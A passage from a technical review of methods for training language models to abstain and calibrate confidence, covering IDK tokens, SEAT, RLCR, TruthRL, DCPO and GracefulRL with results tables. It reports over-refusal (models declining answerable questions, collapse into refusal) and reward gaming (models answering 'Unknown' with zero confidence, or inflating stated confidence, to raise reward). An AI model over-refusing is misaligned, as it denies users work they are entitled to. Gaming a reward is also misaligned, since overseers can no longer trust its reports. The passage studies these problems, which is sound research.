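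*DeclineCraft* (2026) suggests that over-refusal remains a problem. It tests whether models that answer from retrieved documents and their own knowledge abstain when neither is enough. Fine-tuning for abstention raised one 7-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the model then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. Every configuration without this training attempted at least 78.7%. The model had become more cautious but no better at telling which questions to answer, since the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions fell from at least 36 points to 32. When the trained model did answer, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original model on the same questions.

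### A separate token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, changed the loss itself. They added a new token, IDK, to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text, so the method needs no labelled questions. At each position, the model predicts the next token. If the correct token is already the most probable one, the loss is

−log p(correct) − log(1 − p(IDK))

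The second term penalises any probability on IDK when the model knows the answer. If another token is more probable, the training target is split between the correct token and IDK. The share that goes to IDK is

λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct) / p(top))

Suppose the text reads "Ulan Bator is the capital of", and the model gives "China" a probability of 0.6 and "Mongolia" 0.15. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.15/0.6) = 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "Mongolia" and 37.5% IDK. The factor of ½ ensures that IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token in any one example. IDK can still become the model's top choice, because the correct token varies across unfamiliar facts while IDK stays the same.

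They trained Mistral-7B this way on a billion tokens and compared it with methods that leave the model unchanged. One accepts an answer only if its first token is probable enough. Another, semantic entropy, samples several answers and accepts one only if more than half of them agree in meaning. In the table, precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly.

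| Method | TriviaQA: precision | Recall | PopQA: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 52.0% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Probability threshold | 70.4% | 41.1% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5% | 52.5% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| IDK training | 72.5% | 52.0% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, IDK training removed many errors and almost no right answers, but on PopQA, another set of factual questions, the model lost more than two fifths of its right answers. Cohen and colleagues found that IDK training beat semantic entropy by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across five datasets on F1, which combines precision and recall. IDK training is more practical, however, because it needs one answer per question, whereas semantic entropy needs several.

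The loss can also be unstable. Without the cap and the penalty on unnecessary IDK predictions, models learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with both safeguards, training broke down in the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could fine-tune an IDK-trained model on a specific task, but their tests don't show whether the IDK behaviour would remain.

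### SEAT: protecting abstention during fine-tuning

Many chat models already decline questions about people or events they have never encountered. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show how easily fine-tuning removes this behaviour. They asked Llama3-8B-Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell had announced in April 2025, an event that came after the model's training data ended. The original model replied that it had no information. After full fine-tuning on questions about fictional contracts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died, when the correct answer was Pope Francis.

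SEAT, short for Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning, tries to prevent this while the model learns new facts. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the weights to train and freeze the rest. In a test of different proportions, freezing 80% worked best.
2. Copy each training question and replace its subject with an invented name.
3. Train on the original questions as usual. On the copies, penalise the fine-tuned model for departing from the original model's predictions.

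The loss is

fine-tuning loss + γ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model on the renamed questions)

with γ set to 1. One of the training sets includes fictional companies with names such as Wnzatj SAS. Suppose the model has to learn that the address of Wnzatj SAS in a certain contract is 941 Tncnje Way. The copy might ask for the address of "Qomvre SAS" instead. The original model has never heard of this company, so suppose it gives a 95% probability to starting an apology and 5% to starting an address.

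If learning the first address has made the model 90% likely to give an address for Qomvre too, the KL divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or about 1.99. If the model is still 90% likely to apologise, the divergence is only about 0.02. The penalty therefore pushes the model back towards declining the question about Qomvre. It doesn't apply to the question about Wnzatj, so the model can still learn that answer.

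This is a much narrower constraint than the general KL penalty described earlier. It also needs no examples of good refusals, because the original model supplies them. Like any KL penalty, it can preserve only behavior the original model already has, so Shen and colleagues checked beforehand that both of their models declined to answer such questions.

### How well SEAT worked

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of new facts: 20 fictional contracts, 200 fictional authors, and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a creature from a made-up place. Human judges gave a reply 1 point if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the content of the question, and 0 otherwise.

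The comparison included two standard ways of preventing a model from forgetting earlier training. Experience replay mixes old examples into the new data. In this case, the old examples were questions the model had not encountered, used as examples of abstention and equal in number to the new facts. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how strongly each weight affects earlier behaviour and penalises changes to the most important ones. The table gives the average human score.

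| Method | Llama3: contracts | Authors | News | Qwen2.5: contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| R-Tuning | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Experience replay | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SEAT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

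With every method, the models learned the new facts almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.97 out of 1 for overlap between their answers and the reference answers. This score is for the training questions, so it measures memorisation and not whether the models could apply the facts elsewhere.

SEAT's lead over full fine-tuning is too large to result from how refusals were scored, but its lead over replay is less certain for Llama3 trained on the contracts. Shen and colleagues also counted refusals automatically by searching for common phrases, and this count gives SEAT 0.84 and replay 0.79, a much smaller gap than the judges' 0.95 and 0.81. The automatic count misses refusals with unusual wording, but the judges may have been generous. They accepted one reply as an admission of ignorance even though it explained at length how companies usually choose a shipping method and never said that the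 model hadn't seen the contract.

R-Tuning's scores near zero are also hard to interpret. In the original method, the model answers first, then expresses any doubt in response to a second prompt about whether it is sure. The one R-Tuning reply that Shen and colleagues print is a bare wrong answer, so the test may have missed doubts that a second prompt would have revealed.

Many of the test questions contain obvious clues, such as the word "imaginary" or a nonsense name in capitals. Shen and colleagues therefore also asked models trained on the contracts about the fictional authors, and vice versa. SEAT scored between 0.91 and 0.96. To check for over-refusal, they asked well-known factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, and the models answered 99% of them correctly. This rules out blanket refusal, but a model could pass while declining harder questions it used to answer.

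A company that fine-tunes a model on some of its contracts would care most about questions on the contracts it left out. The paper gives examples of this case but no score. When asked for the delivery address in an unseen contract, the fully fine-tuned model made up a street and number, while the SEAT model replied that it had no information about the contract.

### What each part contributes, and the cost

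Freezing weights and penalising changes on renamed questions each preserved much of the abstention. For Llama3 trained on the contracts, the score was 0 with neither, 0.63 with the penalty alone, 0.81 with random freezing alone, and 0.95 with both. Random freezing alone did as well as experience replay in this setting, even though it used no examples of abstention. Freezing the weights that mattered most for abstention, instead of random ones, raised the score from 0.81 to 0.91, but the choice of weights made almost no difference once the penalty was added.

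These ablations show that the KL penalty helps, but they don't fully establish the role of the invented names because they don't test the same penalty on other text, such as the training questions with their original names.

Training fewer parameters does not fully explain the effect of freezing. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than SEAT, yet it scored 0 on the contracts, possibly because its correction can change every entry of a weight matrix, while SEAT leaves 80% of the entries unchanged. Shen and colleagues link the loss of abstention to how far the model's internal activations move.

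SEAT had little effect on general ability. After training on the contracts, Llama3's accuracy changed from 63.8% to 64.0% on MMLU and from 76.3% to 74.3% on school mathematics. It rose from 51.0% to 57.6% on TriviaQA, which is further evidence against widespread over-refusal. However, the experiments differ greatly from typical domain fine-tuning. The models memorised small collections of facts rather than learning a skill such as diagnosis, which requires combining learned facts to answer each new question.

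### Remembering facts and admitting ignorance

A broader constraint can protect what a model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had already known before training. Accuracy on these test facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

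Their remedy is self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts only, saved a copy, then trained on the full mixture with a KL penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. Unlike SEAT's, this penalty applies to the training questions themselves. It cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% without the penalty.

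Methods that constrain the weights helped much less. Final accuracy on the known facts was 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, 83% with elastic weight consolidation, 83% with LoRA and 91% with self-distillation. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy at 93%, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. This approach would suit a developer who wants to teach a format or style rather than new information.

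Kaplan and colleagues measured retained knowledge, not abstention. A model could retain all its earlier knowledge and still make up an answer to every question it can't answer. Self-distillation might even make that behaviour permanent, because the saved copy has already had one pass of training in which every question received an answer. If that pass weakened the model's tendency to decline, the penalty would keep the model close to that weakened version. These results don't show how a self-distilled model would score on Shen and colleagues' test.

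The study is still relevant to SEAT because it examines how new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by no more than 4 for the identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, the losses at four increasing levels of resemblance to real names were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

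They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each name to an answer. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old name by

learning rate × effect on that answer × (k_new · k_old)

where k_new and k_old are the vectors that represent the two names. The dot product is large when the names have similar representations and near zero when they don't. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, while learning the same fact about a random identifier hardly affects Milan.

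If the same process affects unknown names, learning one company's address would make the model more likely to supply an address for similar companies it has never seen. SEAT applies its penalty to such neighbours, which suggests that the invented names should resemble those in the training data. For a model that learns from patient records, a realistic surname would probably protect better than a random string, because it is closer to the names of patients the model hasn't seen. Shen and colleagues generated their replacement names at random and did not compare different kinds of name.

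Similarity between names can't account for all the lost abstention. Llama3 stopped declining questions about nonsense creatures after full fine-tuning on real news, although the two have few names in common. A simpler explanation for that case is that every training question had an answer, so the model learned to answer whatever it was asked. Kaplan and colleagues argue against this explanation for forgotten facts, because the random identifiers also came with answers and did little damage, but they didn't measure abstention, so their experiment doesn't rule it out there. Experience replay addresses this cause directly by including questions the model should decline, and it preserved more than half of the abstention in five of the six settings. SEAT's renamed questions may work partly in the same way, since they also train the model on questions it can't answer.

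## Reinforcement learning experiments: rewarding calibrated confidence and justified abstention

Supervised training needs a target for every example, such as an apology or a confidence phrase, and that target goes out of date as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the trainer scores the confidence or refusal that comes with them, so the feedback stays current as the model changes. The early experiments tried to fix RLHF, where the reward model caused part of the problem.

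### Reward models that preferred confident answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response they took from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. One copy ended with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models usually scored the confident copy higher, even when the response was poor. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its reward just by stating high confidence.

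The researchers tried two fixes within proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Neither needs an answer key.

- **PPO-M** corrects the reward model. It trains the reward model to score a preferred response higher when the stated confidence is high, and a rejected response higher when the stated confidence is low.
- **PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The trainer strips the confidence from the response, obtains a reward r for the rest, and then uses r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and "average" is a running average of recent rewards.

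Under PPO-C, a response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For a response 1 point below average, the signs are reversed.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. "Professional knowledge" is a group of four MMLU subjects.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Professional knowledge: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
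|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 48.0% | 0.431 | 0.52 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 50.5% | 0.408 | 0.49 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 50.1% | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 50.2% | 0.385 | 0.49 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 48.0% | 0.332 | 0.53 |

The third row is the fairest baseline for PPO-M because it used the same prompts with an uncorrected reward model. PPO-M had lower ECE than this baseline on all six test sets when Llama answered directly. Conversation quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which scores replies out of 10, PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

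However, AUROC stayed close to 0.5. The fixes lowered the model's confidence overall without helping it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The PPO-C formula may contribute to this. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best strategy is to state 100% for any response likely to beat the reward model's average score and 0% for any other, which means the formula isn't a proper scoring rule. Beating that average also isn't the same as being right.

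The paired copies are good evidence that reward models favour confidence, but the evidence that this harmed calibration is weaker. For Llama, ordinary PPO had lower ECE than the supervised model in 9 of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine of those.

### Scoring stated confidence against the right answer

A trainer with an answer key can score the model's confidence directly against correctness. Damani and colleagues did this with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness score. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

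The experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. To create uncertainty, it left out one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, and both in another third. Training used no KL penalty, which would have kept the model close to the original, so the results show the effect of the reward alone but not whether it works better than such a penalty.

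| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
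| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed almost all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's calibration error, whereas RLVR increased it. RLCR's ECE on those datasets was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

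Simpler methods came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the RLVR model's answer and estimates the chance that it is right. It takes a lot of compute to run, but it does not change the answers. The RLVR model's own token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. These probabilities were far too high overall. Rescaling on held-out questions can often correct this, but the comparison includes no rescaled version. RLCR's clearest advantage was on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and neither alternative exceeded 0.60.

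Most of the calibration gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The gain also varied by model. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

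In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Here the separate classifier did better within the domain, with the same ECE as RLCR and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

Damani and colleagues then added a supervised warm-up because the model's analyses of its mathematics were vague. They fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on five non-mathematical datasets from 50.9% without the warm-up to 43.8%.

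Most of the drop came from how the model filled in the answer field, not from forgetting. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in that field, so scoring only the field can easily make a formatting habit look like lost knowledge. One extra instruction, not to put arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions, raised accuracy to 49.8%.

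### When models gamed the reward

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit rewards that favour a nonsense answer given with zero confidence over an honest attempt. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with six rewards. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems, and the HotpotQA questions have two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath: easy | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Hard | HotpotQA: easy | Hard |
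|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| RLCR, doubled Brier penalty | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 95.0% | 31.4% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 95.1% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

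Doubling the Brier penalty caused accuracy to collapse on DeepMath but made almost no difference on BigMath. On HotpotQA, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same model could learn to solve about half of the easy DeepMath problems under other rewards, so these replies do not appear to be honest abstention.

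The pattern partly fits the theory. With a doubled penalty, giving up has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 50%. The model's chance was well above that on few DeepMath problems, whereas it could solve most of the easy and medium BigMath problems. But it also kept trying the hard BigMath problems, where its accuracy was only 32%. Giving up on those would have earned more reward on average, but the model didn't learn to do so, perhaps because trying earned more on most of the other problems.

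RLCR itself showed no sign of gaming, although accuracy on DeepMath was about 2 points lower than with the correctness reward. With the Brier-log hybrid, accuracy on DeepMath fell by 13 to 20 points, even though no strategy can score higher than honest effort under that reward. This drop is harder to explain, but it shows that a reward can be difficult to train with even when its optimum is right.

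### One reward or two?

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a method that separates calibration from accuracy. The model first answers the question, and reinforcement learning trains only the confidence it then states. The reward is a log score, clipped to limit the penalty for a confident mistake. Before clipping, the penalty for stating 90% confidence is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Because the answer is fixed before scoring begins, the model can't gain by deliberately answering badly.

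Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation with a Brier reward, training only the analysis and confidence tokens of a finished RLVR model. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. Replacing the Brier score with a log score in the joint reward worked slightly less well, with 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

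Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue the opposite, that training for accuracy and calibration through one reward makes the two goals conflict. Confidence tends to be higher on right answers, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, this works against calibration, which requires lower confidence.

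The proof treats the model's accuracy as fixed when it works out how to improve calibration. But raising accuracy also closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. If calibration error is the squared gap and the calculation includes both effects, the agreement between the two updates on any one question is

2 × (confidence − accuracy) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

where R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence attached to each response. Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance. For an overconfident model the expression is therefore never negative, which means that the updates don't conflict. A joint reward may still train badly in practice, but that is a question for experiments.

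Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), trains both abilities at once but gives each its own reward:

1. The model writes several responses to a problem, each with reasoning, an answer and then a confidence.
2. The tokens before the confidence receive a reward for correctness.
3. The confidence tokens lose points for their distance from a target, a weighted average of the whole group's accuracy and the correctness of that one response.
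4. Each reward updates only its own tokens.

Suppose three of eight responses are right, so the group's accuracy is 0.375. If the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the response's own correctness, it is 0.69 for the right responses and 0.19 for the wrong ones. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy, and including each response's correctness trains the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

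Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Most of the accuracy gap between RLCR and ordinary training comes from asking the model to state its confidence, although Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the joint reward. That request alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 60.4% to 57.4%, and RLCR was only 0.9 points below that. RLCR was ahead on three of the five tests and behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each AIME has 30 problems, so RLCR's largest deficit, 7.2 points, amounts to about two problems.

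Two other results are stronger evidence for separation. When the researchers kept DCPO's rewards but let the rewards update all the tokens together, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and ECE doubled. On three programming tests, RLCR scored 5.3, 3.0 and 1.3 points below ordinary training, while DCPO stayed within 0.6 points of it.

In other experiments, RLCR reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Damani and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 0.9 points within the training domain. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and found losses of 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A joint reward can therefore preserve accuracy, but it doesn't do so reliably.

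Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example above, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones does best by stating 19%, because that is the target for five of the eight responses, even though its true success rate is 37.5%.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee added a term to the joint reward. Their model states one confidence in its reasoning (r) and one in its answer (a). The trainer calculates the RLCR reward from a, then subtracts λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right or λ₂r² if it is wrong. They want the model to lower its confidence in an answer when it notices weak steps in the reasoning.

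Nothing in this reward checks the reasoning, however, and the extra term shifts the best strategy. If both weights equal λ and the chance of success is p, the reward is highest at an answer confidence of

p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. With p = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the best figure to state is 54%. The method therefore builds in some underconfidence, which may offset the overconfidence that models usually show on unfamiliar questions.

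| Model and method | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR with a separate estimator | 56.9% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 47.6% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR with a separate estimator | 66.6% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
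| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over RLCR was mainly in the level of confidence, as expected from the formula. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC on mathematics also rose from 0.76 to 0.83. The formula's shift can't explain that rise because it doesn't change the order of the answers. The second confidence may have helped the model notice some of its mistakes.

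The separate estimator showed the same pattern of results as Damani and colleagues' classifier. It ranked mathematics answers at least as well as either added reward did, with no loss of accuracy, but ranked answers on other subjects worse. A developer whose users will ask only about the training domain could therefore omit the added reward if the developer has the resources to run a second model.

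### Rewarding "I don't know"

A reward can also influence whether a model answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Unlike RLCR, TruthRL included a KL penalty in training.

They compared this with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". A supervised baseline learned to say "I don't know" to training questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of all questions. In the first three columns, the model was given retrieved documents.

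| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Declined | Without: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised refusals | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-level reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The two-level reward eliminated abstention, much as the correctness reward did in the experiments on unanswerable mathematics. With documents, treating abstention as neutral reduced wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and right answers by 7.8. The model was right on 70% of the questions it attempted, compared with 52% under the two-level reward. Without documents, TruthRL declined about as many questions as the supervised baseline but got 31.0% right, compared with the baseline's 19.9%, so it was much better at choosing which questions to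 decline.

Models trained with TruthRL could still be too cautious on hard questions. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the two-level reward answered 13.2% of questions correctly without documents. With TruthRL, it answered 3.6% correctly and declined to answer 91%.

The collapse into refusal that Che and colleagues described can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average. Llama without documents would have lost about 27 points per 100 questions by answering them all, yet it kept answering half of them, so meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. The penalty of 1 may have helped prevent a collapse here, because it is the only penalty that GRPO's scaling doesn't distort.

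*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that a related method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty to offer several levels of caution.

### Preventing collapse into refusal

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied collapse in a small maze before turning to language models. An agent could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk down an open passage to a safe square. The goal was worth 1 point and the safe square t points, while hitting a wall or running out of steps earned nothing.

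With t = 0.4, agents trained with two common algorithms, GRPO and the related RLOO, learned within a few updates to always walk to the safe square. Further tests of RLOO found only a narrow usable range of t. At 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled, and at every tested value of 0.3 or higher it stopped pursuing the goal.

The cause resembles the one Che and colleagues identified, where the corrective update fades once the agent almost always takes the safe option. They also proved that an entropy bonus, a common way to encourage varied behaviour, fades in the same way. Arora and colleagues found that such a bonus didn't help in the maze.

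Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − t) × log P(success) + t × log P(no error)

where both a success and a fallback count as "no error". The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. Suppose 16 attempts at a task produce 1 success, 11 fallbacks and 4 errors, with t = 0.4. Under the plain reward, the success is worth 1 and each fallback 0.4, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. GracefulRL gives the success a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/12 = 0.63 and each fallback 0.4/12 = 0.03, a ratio of 19 to 1.

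This also changes the best behaviour. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and can't tell good attempts from bad ones, the plain reward favours never trying when p is below t. In that case, the new objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − t)/(1 − p) of the time, which is 22% for t = 0.8 and p = 0.1. The model therefore makes some errors that it would avoid under the plain reward, but it keeps producing occasional successes to learn from.

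For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model learned five levels of caution, selected by a sentence at the end of the problem. These instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guessing. On AIME problems, moving from the least to the most cautious level cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points.

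Those figures imply that the model solved at most 21% of the problems with the bold setting, and that with the cautious setting it solved at most 18% and declined at least 73%. Up to two thirds of its answers were right with the cautious setting, compared with about a fifth with the bold one. The reward did not include labels for which problems were too hard, so the model learned from its own results which ones to decline.

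GracefulRL also beat RLCR with a confidence threshold applied after training, solving more problems with fewer errors at both model sizes. This counts against the advice to train confidence first and decide about abstention later, but the comparison doesn't isolate that choice because the two methods also reward correct answers differently. RLCR gives little reward for progress on problems that a model almost never solves, whereas GracefulRL gives rare successes extra weight. Some of GracefulRL's lead may therefore come from learning more mathematics, not from better judgement about when to stop. Running RLCR with a larger reward for correctness would help separate the two effects.

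*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains confidence for use with a threshold and scores it over a set of questions at once. The trainer picks a tolerable error rate, finds the confidence threshold that meets it on that set, and rewards confidence above the threshold for correct answers and below it for wrong ones. A second reward encourages finely graded confidence values, because language models tend to use a few round numbers, which are too coarse for a precise threshold.

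It is still unclear whether the answering model itself needs to learn to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning for abstention with a separately trained selector that decides which answers to release, using three training runs with different random seeds. The selector produced the clearest gain. On TriviaQA, it released more answers than a calibrated confidence filter, and a smaller share of its released answers were wrong.

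## Evidence from inside the model: is self-knowledge lost, or only its expression?

If fine-tuning damages only a model's ability to express its self-knowledge, developers can train on the domain as usual and repair the model afterwards, perhaps with a few hundred examples. If it destroys the self-knowledge itself, they have to protect it during training, for example with a term like SEAT's. Researchers can't distinguish the two faults from refusal rates, so they have examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

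### Evidence that self-knowledge survives

Shi and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuning damages only a model's ability to express its self-knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it much less honest on FalseQA, a set of questions with true and false premises. They then trained it on examples of abstention, and its honesty rose sharply within 60 gradient updates. They think such a fast recovery suggests that the model had never lost its sense of what it knows.

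Their more direct evidence comes from linear probes, which here use a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to predict whether a question is answerable. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. These probes might have found a signal that fine-tuning created, so the researchers also trained probes on the original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The AUROC stayed high after both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

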